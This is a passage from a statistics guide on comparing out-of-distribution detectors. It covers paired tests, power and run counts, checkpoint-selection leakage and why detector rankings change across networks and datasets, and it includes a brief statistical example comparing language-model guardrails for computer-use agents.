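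Suppose two detectors have AUROCs of 90.0% and 89.2% on 1,000 inputs of each kind, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. If the errors in the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.31 points and p is about 0.01. Treating the estimates as independent would give a standard error of 0.99 points and p = 0.42. The test assumes independent inputs and test sets large enough for the normal approximation.

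The paired bootstrap also assumes independent inputs, but it works for any score. It is the same as the bootstrap for one detector, except that it scores both detectors on the same drawn inputs and records the difference.

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) used this method to compare language models that act as guardrails by judging whether a computer-using agent's next action is allowed, unrelated to its task or unsafe. They computed the intervals from 10,000 resamples of the test's 324 human-labeled actions.

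| Comparison | Accuracy | Difference and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.1 | 79.9% and 63.3% | +16.6 ± 5.9 points |
| GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% and 60.2% | +3.1 ± 6.2 points |

The first comparison is conclusive, but the second is not, because its interval runs from −3.1 to 9.3 points and so includes zero. Pairing narrowed this interval only moderately. The separate intervals for GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are ± 5.2 and ± 5.4 points, which would give ± 7.5 for the difference if the models' errors were independent. The paired interval is ± 6.2, which implies a correlation of about 0.3. The true uncertainty may be larger, since some of the actions come from the same agent run.

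Two detectors can differ greatly on particular kinds of input even when the difference in their average accuracy is not statistically clear. GPT 5.1 was 17 points more accurate on the 105 actions written to be explicitly unsafe, but 21 points less accurate on 112 actions from newly invented tasks, most of which were harmless but unrelated to the user's request. A different mix of actions could therefore reverse which detector has the higher average accuracy.

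These intervals apply only to the models as tested. To include variation from retraining, a researcher can apply the earlier two-level bootstrap to the difference between the two detectors' scores.

### Almost stochastic order

Some papers compare whole distributions of scores instead of averages. A's scores are stochastically larger than B's if A is at least as good at every quantile, so that A's worst run is at least as good as B's worst, its median at least as good as B's median, and so on. Real results rarely meet this standard exactly. The almost stochastic order test measures how far they fall short with the violation ratio

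$$\varepsilon=\frac{\int_{q_A<q_B}(q_A(t)-q_B(t))^2\,dt}{\int_0^1 (q_A(t)-q_B(t))^2\,dt},$$

where $q_A(t)$ and $q_B(t)$ are the two detectors' scores at quantile $t$. It is 0 if A is never worse and 1 if A is never better. For example, if A's sorted scores are 88, 90 and 92 and B's are 89, 89.5 and 90, the gaps are −1, 0.5 and 2. The squares add up to 5.25, and the one violation contributes 1, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.19. The test then uses a bootstrap to compute an upper confidence bound, $\varepsilon_{\min}$, and declares A better if the bound is below a chosen threshold.

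Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, apply this test to OOD detectors. They ran twenty post-hoc detectors on 396 classifiers, most of them trained with some wrong labels, and did not claim that one detector was better than another when $\varepsilon_{\min}$ was 0.5 or more. In one comparison, they found that rescaling the logits before taking the maximum softmax probability gave an improvement that was statistically significant ($\varepsilon_{\min}=0.05$) but not practically significant.

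Their cut-off of 0.5 is loose. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), whose *deep-significance* software they used, recommend 0.2. In Ulmer and colleagues' simulations, when two sets of 5 to 20 scores came from the same normal distribution, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ was below 0.5 in 17% to 22% of trials and below 0.2 in 3% to 6%. The stricter cut-off misses more real differences. With 20 scores per set and a true difference of a third of a standard deviation, the test at 0.2 missed the difference 85% of the time, compared with 73% for a t-test at the 0.05 level.

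Ulmer and colleagues' implementation of the test also ignores pairing, because it resamples the two sets of scores separately. In the ResNet example, energy would have a violation ratio of 0, since it won on every network. But the separate resamples would vary by far more than 0.03 points, and the resulting bound would be well above 0.2. For post-hoc detectors on shared networks, I would use the paired differences.

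### Differences too small to matter

The smallest difference that matters, or margin, depends on how the detector will be used. If a system receives a million benign prompts a day, a change of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate means 1,000 more or fewer alarms a day, and its operators can judge whether that matters. A detector that needs four networks at run time should have to meet a larger margin than one that needs no extra computation. AUROC is harder to translate into practical consequences, so a margin on the error rate at the intended threshold is usually easier to justify.

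Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, propose instead requiring a high enough probability that A beats B in a single run. This criterion works poorly for post-hoc detectors because the probability depends heavily on whether the detectors share networks and doesn't measure how much better the winner is. Energy beat maximum logit on every shared ResNet, so it would pass despite a lead of 0.03 points. If each detector had its own randomly chosen network, energy would win only about 52% of the time.

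A researcher needs an equivalence test to show that two detectors perform practically the same. A p-value above 0.05 in a test for a difference isn't enough, because a small or noisy experiment can produce one even when the detectors differ. The usual method sets a margin $\delta$ in advance and runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One tests the hypothesis that A is worse than B by $\delta$ or more, and the other that A is better by $\delta$ or more. Rejecting both hypotheses is equivalent to finding that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

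Energy and maximum logit pass this test when the margin is set at 0.5 points. Even with the largest spread consistent with the published figures, the 90% t interval for their difference stays within 0.12 points of zero. The two detectors are therefore reliably different but practically equivalent on those ResNets.

If a difference must exceed five points to matter, the data establish neither a difference between GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor their equivalence. The 90% interval for their difference is about −2 to 8 points, which includes both zero and values above the five-point margin.

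## How many training runs a comparison needs

A comparison needs more training runs when the difference between the two detectors varies more from run to run, or when the researcher wants to detect a smaller lead. Statistical power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a real lead of a stated size exists. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which leaves a 20% chance of missing that lead.

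### The formula for paired runs

Let $\sigma_d$ be the standard deviation of the paired difference over training runs and $\delta$ the smallest lead worth finding, both in points. The mean of $n$ paired differences has a standard error of $\sigma_d/\sqrt n$, and a two-sided test at the 5% level is significant when the mean is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true lead is $\delta$, the observed mean varies around $\delta$ in a roughly normal way. It will pass the cutoff 80% of the time if $\delta$ lies 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

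$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\,\frac{\sigma_d}{\sqrt n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx\frac{7.85\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Halving the lead quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula treats $\sigma_d$ as known, but a real test has to estimate it from the same runs and use the t distribution, which adds about two runs. Each cell below gives the formula's value first, then the number of runs a paired t-test needs.

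| $\sigma_d$ | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=1$ | $\delta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 → 8 | 1.3 → 4 | 0.3 → 3 |
| 1.5 | 71 → 73 | 18 → 20 | 4.4 → 7 |
| 7 | 1,538 → 1,541 | 385 → 387 | 96 → 99 |

All three rows are realistic. On Szyc and colleagues' ResNets with SVHN as the OOD set, maximum softmax probability and energy had standard deviations of 1.09 and 1.52 points. Their difference therefore has a standard deviation of 0.43 points if the two scores are perfectly correlated and 1.87 if they are uncorrelated. Detecting a lead of 1.5 points, the size observed, would take three runs with perfect correlation and 15 with none. The published means and standard deviations don't show how correlated the scores are.

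With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the difference between nearest neighbors and maximum softmax probability has a standard deviation of more than 7 points. But the observed lead was 21.6 points, and four runs are enough to detect a lead that large.

If each detector has its own independently trained networks, the two variances add, and the number of runs for each detector is

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)}{\delta^2},$$

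or $15.7\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$ if both have the same standard deviation $\sigma$. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, applies this formula to scores with a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. It takes 16 seeds on each side to find a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. The t distribution adds about one more on each side.

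Comparing post-hoc detectors on the same networks can avoid most of these training runs. In the earlier example, with standard deviations of 1 point and a correlation of 0.9, four shared networks are enough to detect a one-point lead. With separate networks, each detector would need 17, or 34 in all.

### What three or five runs can find

The same calculation gives the smallest lead that a paired t-test detects 80% of the time with a given number of runs. The last three columns are in points.

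| Paired runs | Smallest lead, in multiples of $\sigma_d$ | $\sigma_d=0.4$ | $\sigma_d=1.5$ | $\sigma_d=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 23 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

Three runs can therefore reliably detect a small lead only when the two detectors' scores rise and fall almost together from run to run. If the true lead equals $\sigma_d$, a t-test on three runs detects it 18% of the time.

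In *Train, Test, Re-evaluate*, Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan (2026) trained networks to locate hands in photographs. Adding synthetic images and then fine-tuning on real ones raised the mean precision score by 8.7 points over three matched seeds (p = 0.071), but they acknowledge that three seeds are too few to rule out chance. The gain was 2.06 times the standard deviation of the paired differences. Even if the true gain were that large, a comparison with three seeds would detect it only about half the time, and 80% power would require five.

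Showing that two methods are practically equal also takes more than a few runs. Knopov and Shvai estimated that their comparison, with two runs per method, had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence within one point of AUROC. Reaching 80% power would take twelve runs per method if the methods were exactly equal, and about 42 runs per method if the true difference were the 0.56 points they observed. These counts are rough because they estimated the spread from only four runs.

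*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) reports that, in one noisy environment, a test on five seeds found no significant difference between the new method and its baselines, while a test on fifteen seeds found a significant difference from every baseline (p < 0.002). A simulation based on the first five seeds, in which the baselines' worst-case scores were 1.5 times as large as the new method's, estimated the test's power at 33% with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen.

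More runs make a test less likely to miss a real lead, but the false positive rate stays at 5%, the test's significance level. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) reports a false positive from reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. A comparison of two groups of five seeds gave p = 0.031, even though both groups ran the same code.

### Estimating the spread first

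The formula needs a value of $\sigma_d$ before the experiment, and researchers usually get one from a small pilot. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests running about ten seeds, calculating the standard deviation of the paired difference, and setting $\delta$ to the smallest improvement the researcher would care about. This is safer than setting $\delta$ to the lead seen in the pilot, because if that lead was too large by luck, the main experiment will have too few runs.

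The pilot can also underestimate the spread between runs. In an example from Colas and colleagues, the correct number of seeds was 17, but a five-seed pilot could easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, which would lower the calculated number to seven. They recommend doing at least 20 pilot runs and then using more seeds than the calculation gives.

Knopov and Shvai measured the effect of this error on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seed. They repeatedly drew a pilot of five runs per method, used its variance to calculate how many runs an equivalence test needed, and then drew that many fresh runs. The design was meant to give 80% power, but it gave 66% at one equivalence margin and 60% at a tighter one, because two-thirds of the pilots led to too few runs. This happened partly because a variance estimated from a few runs falls below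 the true value more often than above it, and partly because the collection includes some unusually bad networks. Ten pilot runs include none of the worst 5% of networks 60% of the time.

Using an upper 80% confidence bound on the pilot variance instead of the estimate raised the power to 80% at the first margin and 78% at the second. It also raised the average number of runs, including the pilot, from 34 to 50 at the first margin and from 77 to 121 at the second. If the paired differences are normally distributed, this correction multiplies the number of runs by 1.7 after a ten-run pilot, by 2.4 after a five-run pilot and by 4.5 after a three-run pilot, which makes a three-run pilot nearly useless for planning.

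Formulas based on a standard deviation can't account for rare failures that didn't occur in the pilot. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes 29 runs if a detector fails on one network in ten, and 59 if it fails on one in twenty.

### A thousand simulations per method

The best evidence on how often five-run experiments in OOD detection disagree with one another is still the 2022 study by Kirchheim and colleagues. In each of their simulations, they split the classes of an image dataset at random into known and unknown ones, trained a ResNet-18 on the known classes, and tested how well a detector separated the two groups. They compared five detectors:

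- maximum softmax probability
- temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax
- ODIN, which also alters each image slightly according to how its score responds
- OpenMax, which adds a score for an "other" class
- Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several passes through the network with random units switched off

One study ran 1,000 simulations per method on datasets of color images, which took about 113 hours on two GPUs. It then drew five of these results per method, recorded which method had the highest average, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. ODIN usually won most often, but temperature scaling and OpenMax each had a substantial chance of winning on every dataset and with every measure. On Tiny ImageNet, measured by one version of the area under the precision-recall curve, all five methods won more than 15% of the time, so a researcher who ran each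 method five times could have reported any of them as the best.

The variation in these results comes from both training noise and the class splits, which change the task. Some splits put similar classes on opposite sides and are harder for every detector. Scores also varied widely among 100 seeds on a single split of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Because the results include variation between splits, the numbers of simulations in this study don't show how many runs are needed on one fixed dataset pair.

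Kirchheim and colleagues also counted how many simulations it took before Welch's t-test, an unpaired test that allows unequal variances, first gave p < 0.05. Only six pairs of methods reached that threshold within five simulations, and some had not reached it after 1,000.

This counting rule has two biases, which work in opposite directions. The first is that stopping at the first significant result makes the count too low, because every additional check is another chance for a fluke. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that if two methods are identical and a researcher tests at the 5% level after each of 1,000 observations, the chance of at least one significant result is about 53%. Even when the methods do differ, the first significant result tends to come before the number of runs needed for 80% power. Some of the six comparisons that reached significance quickly may therefore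 have done so by chance.

Ignoring the pairing overestimates the number of simulations needed, because all five detectors can score the same network on the same class split, and a hard split lowers all their scores together. The two biases would cancel only by accident, and their sizes differ from one comparison to the next. A better estimate would come from drawing many paired samples of each size from the same pool and finding the size at which 80% of them give a significant result.

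The methods in pairings that remained unresolved after 1,000 simulations are nearly equal, relative to the variation between runs. If both methods have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the difference after 1,000 simulations is only $0.045\,\sigma$. A nonsignificant result then means that the 95% interval excludes any difference larger than about $0.18\,\sigma$.

### A different target: the probability of winning

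The number of runs can also be based on the probability that one method beats another in a single run, a criterion from Bouthillier and colleagues. They require evidence that this probability is above 50% and large enough to matter, and suggest 75% as the threshold. For two independent, normally distributed scores with the same spread, 75% corresponds to an average lead of 0.95 standard deviations. Detecting a probability of 75% with 95% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level takes 29 runs. The same calculation gives about 180 runs for a probability of 60% and more than 700 for 55%.

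In simulations based on five deep-learning tasks, they compared this criterion with common practice. Judging from one run of each method produced false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a lead of about two standard deviations, typical of published improvements, missed about 90%. The extra runs didn't help because the required lead stayed the same even as the averages became more precise. Their criterion, also with 50 runs, missed about 30% and produced false positives about 5% of the time.

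For post-hoc detectors, the paired formula is still better for planning. Summarizing each run as a yes or no can also require many runs. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiments with game-playing agents, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of seeds that learned the task would take 93 seeds, and detecting a difference of 5 points would take 369.

### When training is expensive

Training this many networks can take more compute than anyone is likely to use to test a one-point lead. Twenty of Fang and colleagues' ImageNet-1K DenseNets, at 244 GPU-hours each, would take 4,880 GPU-hours, and 387 would keep one GPU busy for almost eleven years.

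The objection that repeated training takes too much compute is much weaker on small datasets. Kirchheim and colleagues needed 113 hours on two GPUs, or 226 GPU-hours. That is about the same as for one DenseNet, though the GPUs may not have been equally fast. Post-hoc detectors can also share the same trained networks, so scoring one more detector takes very little extra compute. Researchers who use three CIFAR-10 networks in a paper could usually train twenty.

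Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 GPU-days. On a 26-game benchmark that needs less compute, where most papers used three or five runs, they trained five algorithms 100 times each. They found that a reliable median score needed 50 to 100 runs, which they considered too many for most projects. Instead, they recommend reporting intervals and using a steadier summary, the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores.

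Reporting a wide interval is good advice for detectors too. The interquartile mean is riskier because it discards the lowest quarter of the scores, so a detector that fails badly on one network in ten could look excellent. Those failures may be what a user most needs to know about.

Public checkpoints are the cheapest substitute for new training runs. Knopov and Shvai's 1,000 classifiers and the 25 BERT models from Sellam and colleagues are free to download. In one comparison of two training settings from a companion collection, ten matched pairs were enough to show equivalence within one point of accuracy, but subsets of two or three pairs rarely were. However, the 1,000 classifiers are small networks that average 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a detector's scores may vary by a different amount on such networks than on good ones. If every paper uses the same few checkpoints, the results also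 share any quirks of those networks, so agreement among the papers is not independent confirmation.

**Fine-tuning from one pretrained network** also takes little compute, but the runs are correlated because they share a starting point. By the earlier formula for grouped inputs, any number of runs with a correlation of $\rho$ is equivalent to at most $1/\rho$ independent runs. If pretraining accounts for 38% of the variance in accuracy, as on two of Knopov and Shvai's BERT tasks, that limit is 2.6 independent runs. The limit may be higher for a paired difference, and it doesn't apply to a claim about that one pretrained model.

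**Repeating only the fast stage** of a longer process has the same weakness. Bouthillier and colleagues compared repeating the whole process, including the search for good training settings, with searching once and repeating only the final training. One hundred full repetitions took 1,070 hours, while 100 repetitions of the final training took 21. When only the starting weights changed, the shorter runs were no more informative than about two full repetitions, even on the task where they worked best. Also varying the data split, data order and other random choices took no extra time and made the shorter runs as informative as between two and 100 full repetitions, depending on the task. A researcher who can't repeat the slow stage should therefore vary everything else that the claim covers, while giving both detectors the same choices in each pair of runs.

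If the budget allows a few repetitions of the expensive stage, a standard result from survey sampling shows how to divide it. Suppose the expensive stage costs $c_1$ and contributes a variance of $\sigma_1^2$, and each repetition of the cheap stage costs $c_2$ and contributes $\sigma_2^2$. The best number of cheap repetitions per expensive one is

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2}}.$$

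When pretraining accounts for 38% of the variance and costs 100 times as much as a refit, the best number of refits per pretrained model, $m$, is about 13. Beyond that, the money is better spent on pretraining another model.

### Choices made after seeing the scores

All these calculations assume that the researcher fixes the number of runs, and the rule for scoring each one, before seeing any results. Choosing either one afterward can introduce an error that more runs will not remove.

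Reporting only the best seeds is the crudest way to skew a comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) notes that it was not uncommon for papers in that field to report only the top few of several runs. If two detectors are equally good and their scores are independent, the best of five runs of one has a five in six chance of beating a single run of the other. If the scores are also normally distributed, the mean of the best three of ten runs overstates the detector's true mean by about 1.07 standard deviations on average. Those three scores also tend to lie close together, which makes the printed ± misleadingly small.

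Adding runs until the result is significant is a mistake that is hard to notice, because each step seems responsible. A researcher who gets p = 0.09 from five seeds may reasonably decide to run more. But someone who tests after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first p < 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. The reported lead also tends to be too large, because the researcher stops when the lead happens to be high.

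Adding runs is legitimate if the plan allows for it. With two equal batches, testing after each one with a threshold of p < 0.029 keeps the overall false-positive rate close to 5%. If the second test was not planned, doubling its p-value corrects for having tested twice, provided there were only two tests. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, this correction raises the p-value from 0.002 to 0.004, still well below 0.05. Reporting both tests, as that paper does, lets readers make the correction themselves.

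The choice of checkpoint, the saved state of a network at some point in training, can matter even more. In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, Lu and Yan (2026) measured the effect of this choice on detectors of anomalous graphs, such as molecules with an unusual structure. These detectors train only on normal graphs because labeled anomalies are scarce, so in real use nobody could choose a checkpoint by how well it finds anomalies. Yet the shared code of UB-GOLD, a benchmark in this field, kept the checkpoint with the highest AUROC on the test set. Of 14 other code bases that Lu and Yan examined, eight used test labels to choose checkpoints or other settings.

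The comparison used checkpoints from the same training runs, so only the selection rule changed. Averaged over 12 detectors and nine datasets, choosing the checkpoint by test labels raised AUROC by 5.12 points over using the final checkpoint, with a 95% interval of 3.97 to 6.24. Many published differences between detectors are smaller than that.

To find out where the gain came from, they chose the checkpoint on one half of the test graphs and measured AUROC on the other half. About half of the gain disappeared because it had come from choosing and reporting on the same graphs, which favors checkpoints that happen to fit one test set. The other half carried over to new graphs, so the chosen checkpoints really were better, but a user without labeled anomalies could not identify them.

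The average gap persisted with new training seeds, as expected, because every run gets the same kind of boost. A thousand runs would give a very narrow interval around a score that is about five points too high. The boost may also differ between detectors, because a detector can gain more from picking the peak if its AUROC fluctuates more during training or is measured more often. SIGNET and CVTGAD kept the top two places under every checkpoint rule when they used the benchmark's tuned settings, but the order below them depended on the rule, the settings and the seed.

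Comparisons between papers can also mislead if each paper uses its own scoring rule. Agarwal and colleagues found this with two game-playing algorithms, DER and CURL. CURL's published score was based on maximum scores, which made CURL look better than DER. When they scored DER the same way, its result was far above CURL's published one.

Post-hoc detectors also have this problem, even though they need no training. On Szyc and colleagues' networks, AUROC on SVHN kept changing late in training, so a researcher could raise the AUROC just by choosing the epoch. Researchers can avoid this by using the final checkpoint or by selecting a checkpoint using only normal validation data. For example, Lu and Yan tested a rule that keeps the checkpoint with the lowest average anomaly score on held-out normal graphs.

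## Why detector rankings change from one dataset to another

A detector ranking holds only for the datasets tested, even after a thousand training runs per detector. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration of this in *No True State-of-the-Art?*. They trained ResNet-34 classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and tested each on five or six OOD sets, for a total of 16 dataset pairs. On every pair they compared maximum softmax probability, Mahalanobis distance and ODIN, which can alter the image slightly before scoring it.

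No detector beat another on all 16 pairs. Mahalanobis distance came closest, with a higher AUROC than maximum softmax probability on 14 pairs and than ODIN on 12. Six of those 14 pairs share the SVHN classifier, and its lead on them was only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The ranking did not hold when the researchers cut the training data to a tenth. Mahalanobis distance then beat maximum softmax probability on only seven pairs and ODIN on three. They attribute this to the amount of data that the covariance matrix needs.

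### A toy example

Tajwar and colleagues also built small datasets in which the position of the points determines which detector performs best. In one, the two ID classes are clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the OOD points cluster around (6.5, 6.5). Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5 along both axes.

A linear classifier puts its boundary about halfway between the two classes, through (−6, −6). For a logistic classifier, the maximum softmax probability of a point at distance $d$ from the boundary is

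$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-kd}},$$

where $k$ is a positive constant that the classifier learns. The centers of the ID classes are 5.7 units from the boundary, and the center of the OOD cluster is 17.7 units from it. The classifier is therefore more confident about every OOD point than about any ID point, and the AUROC is 0%. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point gets 100%, because ID test points have training points close by and the OOD points are about 12 units from any of them.

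In the other example, the OOD points lie around (0, 0), closer to the boundary than any ID point, so maximum softmax probability gets 100%. Most of the ID points are spread thinly around two rings, but a few outliers from one class lie close to the OOD cluster. Many OOD points are therefore nearer to a training point than ordinary ID test points are, and the distance detector gets 32.5%. A version that averages the distances within each class and takes the smaller average gets 100% on the same points, so a detail of the distance formula can matter as much as the choice between distance and confidence.

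### Networks, detectors and OOD sets

In a real network, the positions of the points depend on the training recipe as well as the images. Krumpl and colleagues measured both influences with their 56 ImageNet ResNet-50s, 21 detectors and eight OOD sets. The OOD sets fell into four categories: near, far, extreme (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing) and synthetic (simple artificial images). They used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC as follows.

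| Source of variation | Share of variance | Effect on the order of detectors |
|---|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.2% | none |
| network | 9.7% | none |
| network with OOD category | 3.4% | none |
| detector | 7.1% | sets the average order |
| detector with network | 21.1% | changes it between networks |
| detector with OOD category | 5.3% | changes it between categories |
| all three together | 8.7% | changes it between combinations |
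| OOD sets within a category | 10.6% | partly changes it |

OOD category explains the largest share of the variance, but it raises or lowers all detectors together. The pairing of detector with network explains the next largest share, more than the separate effects of detector and network added together. Excluding the last row, terms that involve the detector make up 42% of the variance, and only a sixth of that comes from a consistent order of detectors.

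The pairing of detector and network also has four times the share of the pairing of detector and OOD category. A paper that adds OOD sets but keeps one network therefore doesn't test the larger cause of ranking reversals in this experiment.

One such reversal involves ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy score. The table gives FPR95 with iNaturalist photographs as the OOD set. MixUp and CutMix blend training images, and TorchVision 2 is a newer recipe that combines them with other techniques.

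| Training recipe | Accuracy | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct's rate of wrongly accepting OOD images is 14 percentage points lower than maximum logit's on the original network but 11 points higher on the most accurate one. Krumpl and colleagues found that the newer training recipes make the features smaller and sparser. These changes disrupt the pattern of high activations that ReAct relies on.

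The study includes only one network per recipe, so its "network" terms mix the effect of the recipe with chance variation in a single training run. Four of the networks allow a rough check because their recipes add adversarial perturbations so small (zero in one case) that they nearly repeat ordinary training. Their AUROCs, averaged over all detectors and OOD sets, lie between 88.4% and 88.9%, while the lowest average in the full collection is 70.6%. Chance variation therefore seems to explain little of the difference in overall averages. It could still explain part of the 21%, because averaging over 21 detectors would hide a run that raised one detector's AUROC and lowered another's.

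The share of variance each factor explains also depends on which OOD sets the researchers chose. Without the near-OOD sets, OOD category explains about 7% of the variance, and the pairing of detector with network explains about a third. All detectors do poorly on the near-OOD sets, so the network makes less difference there.

### Near and far OOD sets

Tajwar and colleagues' results for a CIFAR-100 classifier illustrate several causes of ranking reversals. This table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over three runs. "Fixed" means one setting for every OOD set, and "tuned" means the best setting for each.

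| OOD set | Maximum softmax | ODIN, fixed | Mahalanobis, fixed | ODIN, tuned | Mahalanobis, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 |
| STL-10 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 77.6 | 79.8 | 77.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 81.2 | 83.1 | 83.7 | 90.1 | 89.3 |
| LSUN | 82.7 | 84.7 | 86.9 | 91.5 | 91.8 |
| SVHN | 80.7 | 81.2 | 88.1 | 96.2 | 94.3 |

Maximum softmax probability beats Mahalanobis distance by 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 and loses to it by 7.4 on SVHN. CIFAR-10 is a near set because its photographs of animals and vehicles are much like those in CIFAR-100. Such an image can have features close to the training data and still resemble several classes, which lowers the largest probability. SVHN's house numbers look unlike anything in CIFAR-100, so distance is more informative.

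Mahalanobis distance lost to maximum softmax probability on only two of the 16 dataset pairs, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with STL-10. These two comparisons are nearly the same, because STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

The distinction between near and far OOD sets is also too coarse to predict which detector wins. Mahalanobis distance won by 89.7% to 86.7% on another near pair, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. On the ResNets that Szyc and colleagues trained, it lost on the same pair by 22 points. The two groups used different networks and training schedules, which can reverse a ranking even when the datasets are the same.

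Detector comparisons are not always more reliable on distant OOD sets. Krumpl and colleagues found that AUROC often varied most between networks on the extreme and synthetic sets, which one might expect to be easy. They suggest that a network's last layer may have discarded the simple visual information that would separate a handwritten digit from a photograph.

### OOD sets that contain ID objects

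Some standard OOD sets for ImageNet contain pictures of ImageNet classes. A detector that accepts such a picture is right, but the benchmark counts an error. Suppose a share $c$ of the supposed OOD images are really ID, and a detector accepts a share $g$ of those images and a share $F$ of the true OOD images. The benchmark then reports

$$\text{FPR95}=(1-c)F+cg .$$

With 10% contamination, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of the ID pictures would get an FPR95 of 9.5% instead of 0%.

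If $g$, the fraction of contaminating images a detector accepts, is the same for every detector, contamination shrinks the gaps between detectors but keeps their order. The order can change when $g$ differs. In an invented example, detector A accepts 20% of true OOD images and 95% of the contaminating ones, while B accepts 24% and 50%. A is better at both tasks, but with 10% contamination the measured acceptance rate is 27.5% for A and 26.6% for B. B ranks higher because it rejects more of the contaminating images, which it should have accepted.

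Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, built a clean test set, NINCO, to remove this error. They found that many detectors work better than earlier results had suggested, but that many combinations of detector and classifier fail on simple artificial images. Results therefore still depend on the network, even with a clean test set. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the NINCO team inspected all 5,879 images by hand. ImageNet-OOD, a larger hand-checked set, has almost 32,000 images in 637 classes.

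Rankings still differ between clean sets. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compares the best detector on each. On NINCO, the lowest FPR95 is 16.9%, from Maha++, a version of Mahalanobis distance that normalizes the features. On ImageNet-OOD, it is 18.8%, from NECO. On the paper's own set of 655 images from ImageNet-1K's validation set, it is 65.0%, again from Maha++. A relative version of Maha++ has the highest AUROC on that set, so the best detector there also depends on the metric.

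With 655 images, the standard error on 65.0% is about two points, too small to explain the 46-point gap from ImageNet-OOD. The sets differ in how hard their images are to distinguish from in-distribution (ID) images, even after their labels have been checked.

### Settings tuned on OOD data

Many detectors have settings that researchers tune on OOD examples. If those examples resemble the test set, tuning gives the detector information about the inputs it will be scored on. In the table above, ODIN trails Mahalanobis distance by 6.9 points on SVHN when both use fixed settings, but leads by 1.9 points when both are tuned. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and a tenth of the training data, tuning raised ODIN's score on SVHN from 55.5% to 93.5% and Mahalanobis distance's from 89.7% to 93.4%.

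Tajwar and colleagues deliberately created a favorable case by tuning detectors on the same OOD set used for the final score. They tried 44 combinations of settings for ODIN and 11 settings for Mahalanobis distance, while maximum softmax probability has nothing to tune. Trying more settings gives a detector more chances to fit the test set, as does choosing among many training checkpoints.

The best detector settings don't transfer well. For the CIFAR-100 classifier with SVHN, the best perturbation size for ODIN was 0.01 with all the training data and 0.1 with a tenth of it, and each value worked very poorly in the other case. With an arbitrary value, ODIN can do worse than maximum softmax probability.

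Different users need different columns of the table. A factory that has photographs of the faults it wants to catch can tune a detector on them, so the tuned comparison is the relevant one. The fixed comparison is fairer for a detector meant to catch inputs that nobody has seen. If a paper tunes one detector but leaves the others at their default settings, the gap between them measures the tuning as well as the method.

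### Resizing, color and other cues

Detectors can also respond to features of an OOD set that are unrelated to what its images show. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, so researchers shrink larger photographs before using them as OOD inputs. Crude shrinking leaves jagged edges that CIFAR images lack. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) tested several resizing methods on LSUN scenes. Nearest-neighbor resizing, which copies single pixels and leaves the most artifacts, gave existing detectors unusually low false positive rates.

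A detector that is sensitive to jagged edges will gain most from a set of badly resized images and may lose that advantage on properly resized ones. Tajwar and colleagues used ready-made resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet in six of their 16 dataset pairs, so some of the ranking reversals they found could be due to how the images were resized.

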